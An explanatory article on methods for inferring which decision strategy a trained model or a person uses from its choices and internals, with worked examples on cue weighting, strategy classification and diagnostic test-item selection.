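# Diagnosing which decision strategy a trained model is using

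## Strategies, heuristics and what it means for a model to use one

A trained model, such as a neural network that sorts loan applications or a language model that answers arithmetic questions, has a decision procedure that nobody wrote down. The procedure results from adjusting very many numerical parameters until the model's outputs are good enough on a set of examples. Two models with the same score may work differently. One may compute the answer that probability theory prescribes, while the other relies on a shortcut that usually gives the same answer. Diagnosing a model's strategy means finding out which procedure it uses. The methods come partly from cognitive psychology, where researchers have long tried to infer how people decide from what they choose, and partly from research on the internal workings of neural networks.

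A *strategy* is a procedure that turns the inputs of a decision into a choice, specified well enough to predict the choice on any item (a single test question). "Weighs the evidence sensibly" doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't predict a specific choice. A *normative algorithm* computes the answer prescribed by the rules of the task, logic or probability. A *heuristic* is a simpler procedure that ignores some relevant information and is right on many items but not all.

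Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics in much the same way, as processes that "ignore part of the information", and treat their accuracy as something to measure case by case. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, simulated judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A heuristic that decides on a single piece of evidence did at least as well as multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several pieces together. A model that scores well may therefore still be using a heuristic.

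### Four cues and three rules

The examples that follow all concern a choice between two options, A and B, one of which is better in some respect that nobody can observe directly. The decider must rely on *cues*, which are pieces of evidence about the options. In the city task, one cue is whether a city has a football team in the major league. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that in 87% of the pairs where only one city had a team, that city was the larger one. This figure is the *cue validity*, the probability that a cue points to the right option when the options differ on that cue.

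v = P(A is better | the cue favours A over B)

A cue's validity excludes pairs in which both options have the same cue value, so a very valid cue can still be nearly useless. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 in the city data, but it differs between the two cities in only 2% of pairs.

The running example has four cues with validities .90, .80, .70 and .60, and the decider knows these numbers. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, gave people a task of this form, with two stocks and four experts, and showed them each expert's past success rate. An item in the running example can be written as a list of four differences, in order of validity: +1 where the cue favours A, -1 where it favours B, and 0 where it ties. On the item (+1, -1, -1, 0), the best cue favours A, the next two favour B,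 and the weakest ties.

*Take-the-best* checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and chooses the option that cue favours. If no cue distinguishes the options, it guesses. Here it stops at the first cue and chooses A.

The *equal-weight rule*, which psychologists also call tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores the cues' validity. If one cue favours A and two favour B, the choice is B.

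The *weighted additive rule* multiplies each difference by its cue's weight and adds the results. With the validities as weights, the sum is .90 - .80 - .70 = -.60, which is negative, so the choice is B.

This item separates take-the-best from the other two rules, but most items do not. Four cues with three possible differences each make 81 items, or 40 if we leave out the item on which every cue ties and count an item and its mirror image (A and B swapped) as one. Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule give opposite answers on only five of these 40. The rules also overlap in human data. Forst and Glöckner had 128 people answer 60 items each. On average, take-the-best agreed with 87% of their choices, the equal-weight rule with 81%, and a version of the weighted additive rule with 89%. Any of these figures, reported alone, would look like decent support for that rule.

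### When the weighted sum is the right answer

The weighted additive rule is the only one of the three that uses all the cues and all the validities, but whether that makes it the normative algorithm depends on the weights.

For matters of preference the weights are simply how much the chooser cares. An example in the Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* compares two hotels on four attributes with importance 10, 6, 3 and 1. The hotels tie on the most important attribute, hotel B is 2 points better on the next, and hotel A is 5 points better on each of the last two. The sum is 0 - 12 + 15 + 5 = 8 in favour of hotel A, and given those weights that is the correct choice. (Take-the-best would stop at the second attribute and book hotel B.)

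Inference is different, because there the weights have to reflect how far each cue ought to shift a belief. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be better before any cue comes in, that a cue is equally reliable whichever option is better, and that the cues are independent once it is settled which option is better. Among the cases where a cue of validity v tells the options apart, it favours A with probability v if A is better, and with probability 1 - v if B is better. Seeing it favour A therefore multiplies the odds on A by v/(1 - v). Independent cues multiply the odds one after another, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

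log odds on A = d₁ log(v₁/(1 - v₁)) + ... + d₄ log(v₄/(1 - v₄))

where d₁ to d₄ are the cue differences. This is again a weighted additive rule, with log(v/(1 - v)) as the weight. Statisticians know it as naive Bayes, "naive" for the assumption of independence. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, showed that under independence it is the optimal rule for this kind of choice.

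In the running example, the Bayesian weights are about 2.20, 1.39, .85 and .41, using natural logarithms. The item (+1, -1, -1, 0) scores 2.20 - 1.39 - .85 = -.04, which slightly favors B. The first cue gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the next two together give odds of 9.33 to 1 for B, so the probability that B is better is only 50.9%. If the errors of the second and third cues had a correlation of even .02, their joint evidence would weaken enough to make A the better choice.

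Raw validities are the wrong weights for inference because they overrate weak cues. A cue with validity .50 is no better than chance and should get a weight of zero, but the raw rule gives it .50. The second item below shows the consequences.

| Item | Take-the-best | Equal-weight rule | Weighted additive, raw validities | Weighted additive, Bayesian weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+1, -1, -1, 0) | A | B | B (-.60) | B (-.04) |
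| (+1, 0, -1, -1) | A | B | B (-.40) | A (+.94) |
| (+1, -1, 0, 0) | A | tie | A (+.10) | A (+.81) |
| (+1, -1, -1, -1) | A | B | B (-1.20) | B (-.44) |

On (+1, 0, -1, -1), the probability that A is better is 72%. Take-the-best correctly chooses A from the first cue alone, but the raw weighted sum of all four cues favors B. Across the 40 items, take-the-best agrees with the Bayesian answer on 38 and the raw weighted sum on 36, so a model that follows the heuristic would look slightly more "rational" on this test than one that uses the raw weighted sum. Forst and Glöckner avoid most of this problem by first subtracting .50 from each validity. With the resulting weights of .40, .30, .20 and .10, the weighted sum never contradicts the Bayesian answer on the 40 items, though it ties on three. *From information processing to decisions* (Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen, 2017) is therefore accurate in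 saying that the weighted additive strategy "approximates rational decisions".

### Strategies that agree on every item

If the weights are instead 8, 4, 2 and 1, the item (+1, -1, -1, 0) scores 8 - 4 - 2 = +2, so the weighted additive rule chooses A, as take-the-best does. The two rules agree on all 81 items because each weight exceeds the sum of the weights after it (8 > 7, 4 > 3, 2 > 1). The first cue that distinguishes the options therefore determines the sign of the sum. Even for (+1, -1, -1, -1), the sum is +1. No number of choices on these items can show which of the two rules produced them.

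In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek reviews this result, using weights in the same proportions, and then asks how often something like it occurs in practice. Linear rules were fitted to 51 real datasets, on subjects from biology to sports. Weights that fall off this steeply were uncommon, appearing on average in 17% of the fitted rules in the versions of the data with yes-or-no cues. Yet going by the first cue that told the options apart gave the same decision as the whole weighted sum in 96% of pairs in the median dataset, and in 85% when the cues were numeric. The two methods therefore seem to be nearly equivalent in ordinary cases, with the exact 8-4-2-1 weights as the limiting case in which they always agree.

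The three rules lie on a continuum. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language models propose theories of human choice and test them in experiments. One resulting theory is a weighted sum in which each validity is first raised to some power. A power of 0 makes all weights equal, which gives the equal-weight rule; a power of 1 gives the raw weighted additive rule; and a large power imitates take-the-best. In the running example, a power of about 5 is large enough, because the fifth powers of the validities are .590, .328, .168 and .078, and the first exceeds the sum of the others, .574.

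Rules that always make the same choices can still reach them by different processes. *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004) describes take-the-best as a search that stops at the first evidence favouring either option, and the rational alternative as one that stops only after collecting all the evidence. When the first cue decides an item, take-the-best reads only that cue, while the weighted sum with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 reads all four.

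Take-the-best and the weighted sum agree on every item with yes-or-no cues, but they can disagree when the cues are ratings. Suppose the first cue favours A by one point, the second favours B by three, and the other two favour neither: (+1, -3, 0, 0). Take-the-best still chooses A, but the weighted sum is 8 - 12 = -4, which favours B. Testing a model only on yes-or-no cues would show exactly how accurate it is on those items, but not which option it would choose here. The main practical reason to care about a model's strategy is that strategies that agree on familiar items can disagree on unfamiliar ones.

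Image classifiers are a well-known real case. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, discuss networks that label ordinary photographs much as people do but label an obvious panda a gibbon after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. They criticise the inference that if a model's outputs correlate with human behaviour, the model does what humans do. The inference fails because very different mechanisms can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs.

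### Matching, representing and using

The sentence "this model uses the weighted additive rule" can mean any of three claims of increasing strength. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

A model *matches* a strategy if it gives the same answers as the strategy on some set of items. It *represents* the strategy if its internal state contains the strategy's intermediate quantities, the values one would write down when working through it by hand. For the weighted additive rule, that quantity is the sum, which is -.60 in the running example. For take-the-best, it is the position of the first cue on which the options differ. The model *uses* the strategy if it computes its answer from those quantities. In that case, changing only the stored sum from -.60 to +.60 should change the answer from B to A.

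A model can match a strategy's choices without representing the strategy's steps. For example, a model that computes the 8-4-2-1 sum matches take-the-best perfectly on yes-or-no cues, but it need not represent which cue first distinguished the options. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make a similar point about large pretrained models as theories of the human mind. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. Two systems that solve the same task agree at what Marr called the computational level, but they can still run different algorithms on different representations.

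A model can also represent a quantity without using it, which is easier to overlook. For example, a model might hold the four cue differences in its internal state and then answer by take-the-best. The weighted sum is a simple linear function of those four numbers, so an observer can recover -.60 from the model's state with perfect accuracy, even though the model never adds anything up and the sum plays no part in its answer.

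A model can also use a strategy without matching it in every case, because it makes occasional errors or mixes strategies. In another theory from the system of Jagadish and colleagues, people switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum from one trial to the next, and a trained network could do the same.

Three kinds of evidence bear on these claims. The first is a decider's choices over many items. Researchers can fit the candidate strategies to these choices statistically, which gives evidence about matching. The second is other observable measures, such as response times, confidence, the information the decider looks up and the reasons it states. These can separate strategies that lead to the same choices through different steps. The third is a network's internals, meaning the numerical states it passes through on the way to its answer. Reading these states gives evidence about representing,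 and altering them and observing the effect on the answer gives evidence about using.

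## Classifying a strategy from a pattern of choices

One way to identify an agent's strategy is to count how many of its choices each candidate strategy predicts and pick the candidate with the highest count. Strategies that mostly agree with each other all score well on this count, as Forst and Glöckner's data showed. Researchers can reduce this problem by using items on which the candidates disagree, such as these three types from the running example.

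| Type | Item | Take-the-best | Weighted additive | Equal-weight rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (+1, +1, -1, 0) | A | A | A |
| 2 | (+1, -1, -1, 0) | A | B | B |
| 3 | (+1, 0, 0, -1) | A | A | guess |

(The weighted additive rule gives these answers with raw validities, with validities minus .50 and with the Bayesian weights.) Counting can mislead even here.

Suppose an agent follows the equal-weight rule perfectly on 100 items of each type. It always chooses A on type 1, always chooses B on type 2, and chooses A about half the time on type 3, where it has to guess. The weighted additive rule predicts 250 of these 300 choices. The equal-weight rule predicts all 200 choices on types 1 and 2, and if each guess counts as half a success, it also scores 250. Counting correct predictions therefore doesn't distinguish the rule the agent uses from one it doesn't use. *Investigating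 intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) gives this bias as a reason to compare likelihoods instead. A strategy's likelihood is the probability of the observed choices if the agent follows that strategy. Here the log-likelihood is -69 for the equal-weight rule and -135 for the weighted additive rule, which correctly favors the equal-weight rule.

*Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (Moshagen and Hilbig, 2011) raises a different objection, that a count treats every departure from a strategy as random. Suppose take-the-best predicts A on 300 items, 100 of each of three types. An agent that chooses A on 70 items of each type and one that chooses A on 100, 100 and 10 both agree with take-the-best on 210 items. The first could well be applying take-the-best and making random errors on 30% of items. The second does the opposite of take-the-best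 on 90 of the 100 items of type 3, so it must be doing something else.

### One error rate for all items

In 2003 the psychologists Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published a method that deals with both problems. Psychologists call it outcome-based classification because it uses only choices.

The researcher first chooses a set of candidate strategies, which usually includes pure guessing. The method can identify only strategies in this set. The researcher then picks several item types on which the candidates disagree (the next section covers how) and writes down each candidate's predicted choice vector, which lists its answer for each type. For take-the-best in the table above, the vector is A, A, A. The agent then answers many items of each type. These should be different items with the same cue pattern, because repeating an identical input adds no information if the network always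 gives it the same output.

The central assumption is that an agent following a strategy makes execution errors at one constant rate, ε, whatever the item type. If a strategy predicts h of the n choices on a type, the likelihood over all types is

L = product over types of C(n, h) × (1 - ε)^h × ε^(n - h)

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h choices out of n. Where a strategy predicts a guess, ε is .50 for that type. Otherwise the researcher uses the value of ε that makes the likelihood as large as possible, which is simply the share of choices that the strategy fails to predict.

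Adjustable parameters help a model to fit noise, so the method compares candidates on the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which charges for them:

BIC = -2 ln L + k ln N

In the BIC formula, k is the number of free parameters and N is the number of observations. A strategy with an error rate to estimate has k = 1, and guessing has k = 0. The model is classified as using the strategy with the lowest BIC.

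Two safeguards remain. One is a ceiling on the error rate, typically .30 or .40, because an agent that departs from a strategy almost half the time is hardly following it. The other is a test of absolute fit. The researcher fits a baseline model with a separate error rate for each type, which reproduces the observed proportions exactly, and computes

G² = 2 × (ln L of the baseline - ln L of the strategy)

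If the model uses the strategy and makes errors at a constant rate, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of item types minus the number of estimated error rates. A large value means that the errors vary across item types by more than chance would explain.

### An agent that chooses A 80, 70 and 60 times

Suppose an agent answers 100 items of each type and chooses A 80 times on type 1, 70 times on type 2 and 60 times on type 3. Take-the-best predicts A throughout, so its errors are the 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 choices of B, and its error rate is 90/300 = .30. Leaving out the terms C(n, h), which are the same for every candidate, its log-likelihood is

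210 ln(.70) + 90 ln(.30) = -74.9 - 108.4 = -183.3

The weighted additive rule predicts A, B and A for the three types, which matches 80 + 30 + 60 = 170 of the choices. The equal-weight rule matches 80 + 30 = 110 of the 200 choices on the first two types and predicts a guess on the third.

| Candidate | Choices predicted | Error rate | Log-likelihood | BIC (N = 300) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
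| Take-the-best | 210 of 300 | .30 | -183.3 | 372.2 |
| Weighted additive | 170 of 300 | .43 | -205.3 | 416.2 |
| Equal-weight rule | 110 of 200 | .45 | -206.9 | 419.6 |
| Guessing | none | .50 (fixed) | -207.9 | 415.9 |

Take-the-best beats guessing, the runner-up, by more than 43 points. If one of the four candidates had to be true and all were equally probable beforehand, that gap would correspond to odds of about three billion to one for take-the-best over guessing. Take-the-best also stays under the ceiling, but only barely if the ceiling is .30.

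The best-fitting candidate fails the test of absolute fit. The baseline's log-likelihood is -178.4, so G² is about 9.7 on 2 degrees of freedom. If the model followed this strategy with a constant error rate, a value that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The other three candidates fit worse, so the model may well be using none of the four strategies.

The test is important because the likelihood of take-the-best depends only on the total number of errors. For any strategy that never predicts a guess, ranking by likelihood therefore amounts to counting errors. Take-the-best has the same log-likelihood, -183.3, for agents that choose A 70, 70 and 70 times, 80, 70 and 60 times, or 100, 100 and 10 times. G² separates the three agents, with values of 0, 9.7 and about 300.

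The agent could instead be using a weighted sum with unexpected weights. If the four cues have weights of 1.20, .27, .08 and .79, and the probability of choosing A rises with the sum along the usual logistic curve, the agent will choose A on 80%, 70% and 60% of the items. A person who knows the validities would be very unlikely to give the weakest cue almost three times the weight of the second-best, but a trained network might if its training data happened to reward it. Rejecting the "weighted additive" entry in a candidate set rules out only one particular set of weights.

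The rejection is not overwhelming, either. With N = 300, the baseline has a BIC of 374.0, slightly worse than take-the-best, because BIC penalizes its three parameters. With twice as many choices in the same proportions, the baseline would have the better BIC. Glöckner also points out that the right N is sometimes the number of item types rather than the total number of choices. With N = 3, the baseline already has a better BIC than take-the-best.

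### Errors that depend on the evidence

The method's most questionable assumption is that the error rate is the same for every item type. With weights of .40, .30, .20 and .10, the weighted sum favours A by .50 on type 1 and by .30 on type 3, but favours B by only .10 on type 2. An agent that adds up evidence imperfectly should make most of its errors on type 2, where the sum is close to zero.

Suppose the model chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(-4s)), where s is the weighted sum. That gives 88, 40 and 77 choices of A per hundred. The weighted additive rule is correct and has the highest likelihood of the four candidates, but its G² is about 22, so the test of absolute fit rejects it.

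The repair is to let the error rates differ but to fix their order. The probabilistic weighted additive rule requires only that

ε₁ ≤ ε₃ ≤ ε₂ ≤ .50

so it accommodates this agent without committing to an exact curve. It doesn't rescue the agent that chose A 80, 70 and 60 times, because an agent that picks A on 70% of type 2 is wrong there more than half the time by the weighted additive rule.

Heck and colleagues built a similar version of take-the-best, in which errors become more frequent when there are more cues to check. Take-the-best stops at the first cue on all three types above, so the probabilistic version also predicts a constant error rate and fails as the original does.

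BIC is unsuitable when a strategy's error rates must follow an order, because it penalizes the number of free parameters and ignores restrictions on their values. The probabilistic weighted additive rule and the baseline each have three free parameters, so they receive the same penalty. But the baseline allows any combination of three error rates, while the rule's ordering and its ceiling of .50 allow only 1/48 of those combinations. *A shift in strategy or “error”?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) describes the same problem with two one-parameter versions of a single strategy, one allowing error rates up to .03 and the other up to .20. The looser version always fits at least as well, so BIC can never favour the stricter one, even for an agent that makes no errors.

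They therefore use *normalized maximum likelihood*, which divides a model's best likelihood on the observed data by the sum of its best likelihoods on all the data sets that could have occurred. A model that can fit almost any data set has a large sum, which lowers its score. For ten choices on a single item type, the sum is 1.26 for the strict version and 2.01 for the loose one. With no errors, both versions fit perfectly, but the strict version scores higher (.79 against .50). With two errors, the loose version scores higher (.15 against .03). The approach belongs to the *minimum description length* tradition, in which the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data.

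A *Bayes factor* serves a similar purpose by comparing the models' average likelihoods over all the parameter values they allow, weighting each value by how plausible it was before seeing the data. Many of a flexible model's parameter values fit badly, which lowers its average.

Heck and colleagues applied both criteria to 104 people, each of whom made 40 choices on each of four item types. *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions* (Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen, 2017), a poster on the same experiment, gives the details. In one item type, (+1, -1, -1, 0), take-the-best needed one step, but the Bayesian weights favoured B by only .04. Another type had three tied cues, so take-the-best had to check all four.

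The probabilistic version of take-the-best was the best description of only 3 of the 104 people. Some version of the weighted additive rule best described 78%, whichever criterion the researchers used. Under normalized maximum likelihood, the constant-error version took 46% and the ordered version 32%, and these shares swapped under the Bayes factor. However, the poster's discussion describes the opposite tendency, so it is unclear which criterion favours which version. The finding that most people integrated the cues looks solid, but which error model describes them better depends on the criterion.

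Glöckner notes that even a small share of people classified as take-the-best users is an upper limit, because anyone who uses a weighted sum with steep enough weights gets the same label.

### Switching between strategies

An agent may also switch between several strategies rather than follow a single one with errors. Davis-Stober and Brown give the example of a diner who orders the cheapest dish on some days and the best one on others. They represent each strategy as a list giving the probability of choosing A on each item type. For the three item types here, take-the-best is (1, 1, 1) and the weighted additive rule is (1, 0, 1). A mixture is a weighted average of such lists, so an agent that uses each rule half the time has the list (1, .5, 1). In their mixture models, all the variation comes from switching and none from execution errors, although they note that researchers could combine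 the two. When they reanalysed existing data on preferences, a single strategy with error fitted some people best, and a mixture fitted others.

No mixture of the four candidate strategies can explain the agent that chose A 80, 70 and 60 times on types 1, 2 and 3. For take-the-best, the equal-weight rule and guessing, the probability of choosing A on type 3 equals the average of the probabilities on types 1 and 2. For the weighted additive rule, it is higher than that average. Any mixture of the four must therefore choose A on type 3 at least as often as the average, which is 75% for this agent. The agent chose A on type 3 only 60% of the time, about 2.6 standard errors too low.

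A mixture of two strategies can produce the same choices as a single strategy that sometimes guesses. The list (1, .5, 1) fits a mixture, but it also fits a probabilistic weighted additive rule that makes no errors on types 1 and 3 and guesses on type 2, where the evidence is nearly balanced. Telling the two explanations apart would require more item types or evidence other than choices.

### The same ten policies for people and networks

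The method can be applied to neural networks as well as people. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, used one version of it on 207 people and 207 small neural networks. Each sorted eight cartoon bugs, defined by three yes-or-no features, into good and bad. A rule based on one feature is right for six of the bugs, and the other two are exceptions. Using the rule alone is a heuristic in the sense used here, while the correct procedure also accounts for the exceptions.

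People learned from feedback in five blocks of 48 trials, then classified each bug twice without feedback. One group saw exceptions on a quarter of trials throughout. The share of exceptions rose from zero to half for a second group and fell from half to zero for a third. Each network had 32 hidden units and learned from the exact sequence of trials that one participant saw.

The candidate set had ten policies: the rule, the rule plus exceptions, the rule reversed, four rules based on an irrelevant feature, two constant answers, and random responding. The researchers fitted one error rate (the lapse rate) for each policy except random responding, then compared the policies by BIC. Random responding has no fitted parameter, so BIC doesn't penalize it, and it beats policies with only weak support. In a block of 48 trials, a policy must predict at least 31 responses to beat random responding.

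The results at the final test were as follows.

| Exceptions during training | Learners | Rule plus exceptions | Rule only | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing | People | 65.3% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Increasing | Networks | 51.4% | 19.4% | 29.2% |
| Constant | People | 44.4% | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| Constant | Networks | 41.3% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Decreasing | People | 19.4% | 56.9% | 23.6% |
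| Decreasing | Networks | 29.2% | 58.3% | 12.5% |

Across all three groups, 43% of people and 41% of networks ended up using the rule plus exceptions, while 37% of people and 39% of networks used the rule alone. Training order shifted both kinds of learner in the same direction. Rubruck and colleagues also compared the full distributions of strategies in each block. The average difference between people and networks trained on the same order was .091, compared with about .120 when networks were assigned to orders at random. None of the 5,000 random assignments produced a difference as small as .091. Some of the resemblance arose because the researchers had chosen the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random responses to reproduce human accuracy.

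The rule and the rule plus exceptions give different answers only on the two exceptional bugs, so we cannot tell from a block without exceptions which of the two a learner is following, however many trials it contains. Rubruck and colleagues left those blocks unclassified, which were the first block for the group with increasing exceptions and the last for the group with decreasing ones.

The same limit applies, less obviously, to the blocks they did classify. Only four of the 16 responses in the final test involve exceptions, so the choice between the two main labels rests on four responses per learner. The networks' responses also included enough added randomness that a network that had learned everything perfectly would answer each item wrongly 15% of the time. Such a network would get exactly two of the four exceptions right about one time in ten, leaving the two labels tied.

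The procedure also does not test whether the best-fitting strategy fits the choices well. A learner who has memorised only one of the two exceptions agrees with the rule on seven of the eight bugs, and with the rule plus exceptions on seven. Neither label is correct, but both fit much better than random responding. The group percentages are probably informative about the effect of training order, but the label for an individual network is less reliable.

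### Reading a strategy off the weights

Inferring the strategy from choices may still be useful when a network's design exposes its cue weights. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on thousands of decision problems that a language model wrote. They call the resulting models ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference". For choices between two options with four attributes, an ERMI network outputs a weight for each attribute, multiplies it by the difference between the options on that attribute and adds up the results.

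They summarised the weights with the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes:

G = (sum of |wᵢ - wⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2d × sum of the weights)

where d is the number of attributes. It is 0 when all weights are equal and .75 when only one of four weights differs from zero. The average was .34 for networks trained on problems whose attributes came in order of importance, .07 where higher values of every attribute were meant to be better, and .18 where neither held. Jagadish and colleagues interpret these as one-reason decision making, equal weighting and a weighted combination, the strategies that people use under the corresponding conditions.

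The weights from the running example show how far such an interpretation can go.

| Weights | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 0 |
| Raw validities (.90, .80, .70, .60) | .08 |
| Validities minus .50 (.40, .30, .20, .10) | .25 |
| Bayesian (2.20, 1.39, .85, .41) | .30 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | .38 |
| One cue only | .75 |

A single coefficient doesn't identify a strategy. A value of .07 is about what raw validities give, and those weights don't always produce the same choices as equal weights. A value of .34 lies between the Bayesian weights and weights that imitate take-the-best, but it also fits the weights 1, 1, .19 and .19, where two cues matter equally and no single cue decides the choice. The comparison between conditions shows that training on ordered attributes made the weights more unequal, but every ERMI network computes a weighted sum by construction, however unequal its weights.

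### Training a classifier on simulated players

Instead of fitting candidates one by one, researchers can also simulate many agents with known strategies and train a classifier to tell them apart. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* for language models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

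The simulated players used four well-known strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (copy the other player's last move), and win-stay-lose-shift (repeat a move after a good outcome and change it after a bad one). The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on the sequences of moves, with and without 5% random errors. The best classifier, a network designed for sequences, identified the correct strategy about 94% of the time on the sequences with errors.

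They then applied the classifier to ten-round games between language models and kept only cases where it gave one strategy a probability above .9. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while unconditional cooperation was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%).

This approach is practical when strategies depend on a long history and a table of item types would be hard to write. Unlike Bröder and Schiffer's method, it doesn't estimate an error rate for each agent or test absolute fit. The error rate comes from the simulations, so a language model that slips on 20% of its moves is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so a player using a fifth strategy can still receive a probability of .95 for one of the four. The filter at .9 removes cases in which the probability is split between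 labels, but it can keep cases in which all the labels are wrong. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that their four strategies may miss hybrids and that ten rounds may be too few for stable behaviour to appear.

A short game can also fit several labels. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, then always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift predict the same moves. A classifier that can output only one label will choose the strategy that produced that sequence most often in its training data, which depends on the opponents the researchers simulated. Huynh and colleagues therefore added rules that assign every label consistent with the moves. These rules show which labels remain possible, but telling those strategies apart would require an opponent who defects at some point.

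## Designing test items on which strategies disagree

Choices can distinguish between two strategies only on diagnostic items, where the strategies predict different responses. Ordinary items often aren't diagnostic, so a strategy that hardly anyone uses can seem well supported, as happened with a heuristic for choosing between gambles.

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choose between gambles without trading gains off against probabilities. Their heuristic resembles take-the-best. When each gamble pays either a smaller or a larger gain, it has three steps:

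1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer (rounded to a number such as 100, 200 or 500), choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

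One rival was cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight outcomes by distorted versions of their probabilities and add up the results. Across 260 problems from earlier research, the priority heuristic correctly predicted the majority's choice in 87%, compared with 77% for cumulative prospect theory, averaged over several sets of parameters. However, Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, point out that the heuristic and one version of prospect theory made the same prediction on 89% of the tasks. Out of 100 such tasks, the predictions would differ on only 11, so the heuristic could be wrong on all 11 and still score 89%.

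Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, ran three studies with diagnostic tasks. The priority heuristic predicted choices well when its predictions matched those of prospect theory and very poorly when they differed.

Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*, shows how the overlap arises, using pairs of gambles like these.

| Pair | First gamble | Second gamble | Priority heuristic | Minimum gain, maximum gain and expected value |
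| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,000 (50%) or 1,300 (50%) | 3,900 (35%) or 1,000 (65%) | First | All favour the first |
| 2 | 4,000 (40%) or 1,200 (60%) | 3,150 (50%) or 950 (50%) | Second | All favour the first |

In both pairs, the minimum gains are too close to settle the choice, so the heuristic's choice depends on the probabilities. Someone who picks the first gamble in pair 1 could have any of four reasons. In pair 2, only the probabilities favour the second gamble.

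Hilbig gave 41 people 36 pairs, nine at each level of agreement between the heuristic and the other three reasons. Their choices matched the heuristic 19% of the time when no other reason agreed with it, 39% when one did, and 96% when two or three did. If they had decided on one reason and ignored the rest, the level of agreement shouldn't have mattered. The overall rate was 63%, but it depends mostly on the mix of items. The same people would have matched the heuristic 96% of the time on a test made up only of pairs where at least two other reasons agreed with it, and 19% on one where none did.

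Each person might follow a heuristic of this kind but check the reasons in a different order, so Hilbig tried all six orders and used the best-fitting one for each person. Agreement still rose from 27% with no supporting reason to 96% with three.

### Selecting items by how far the predictions diverge

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) state in *Position* that a behavioural test for AI agents has to give different results whenever the agents' strategies differ, even if their scores are the same. With two candidate strategies, a researcher can find suitable items by hand, but five candidates make ten pairs, and an item that separates one pair may not separate the others.

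Jekel and colleagues automated the search with a procedure called Euclidian Diagnostic Task Selection, which starts from every possible item. Two options with four yes-or-no cues have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of cue values. Removing the 16 in which the options are identical leaves 240. Half of these are mirror images of the other half, with A and B swapped, so removing the duplicates leaves 120. Many of those differ only in whether a tied cue is positive or negative for both options, which makes no difference to the strategies. Merging them leaves the 40 items in the running example.

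The selection then has five steps:

1. Write down what each candidate predicts on each item. For choices, use 1 for A, 0 for B and .5 for a guess. If the study also measures decision time or confidence, rescale those predictions to run from 0 to 1.
2. For every pair of candidates, calculate the distance between their predictions on each item. Then rescale each pair's distances so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.
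3. Average each item's distances over all pairs of candidates. This average is the item's diagnosticity.
4. Sort the items by diagnosticity and take as many as needed from the top. Jekel and colleagues took six and used each ten times.
5. Check that at least one selected item separates each pair of candidates well. If a pair's largest distance is below a threshold (.75 in their simulation), replace items from the bottom of the selection with the next ones on the list. If no replacement works, lower the threshold and repeat.

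The distance in step 2 is Euclidean, which means the square root of the summed squared differences:

D = √((choice₁ - choice₂)² + (time₁ - time₂)² + (confidence₁ - confidence₂)²)

With choices alone, D is the gap between the two predictions. The table shows the first three steps applied to some items from the running example, with take-the-best (TTB), the equal-weight rule (EQW) and the weighted additive rule (WADD) as candidates. The WADD weights are the validities minus .50, which gives .40, .30, .20 and .10.

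| Item | TTB | EQW | WADD | TTB-EQW | TTB-WADD | EQW-WADD | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+1, -1, -1, 0) | A | B | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | .67 |
| (+1, -1, -1, -1) | A | B | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | .67 |
| (+1, 0, -1, -1) | A | B | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | .67 |
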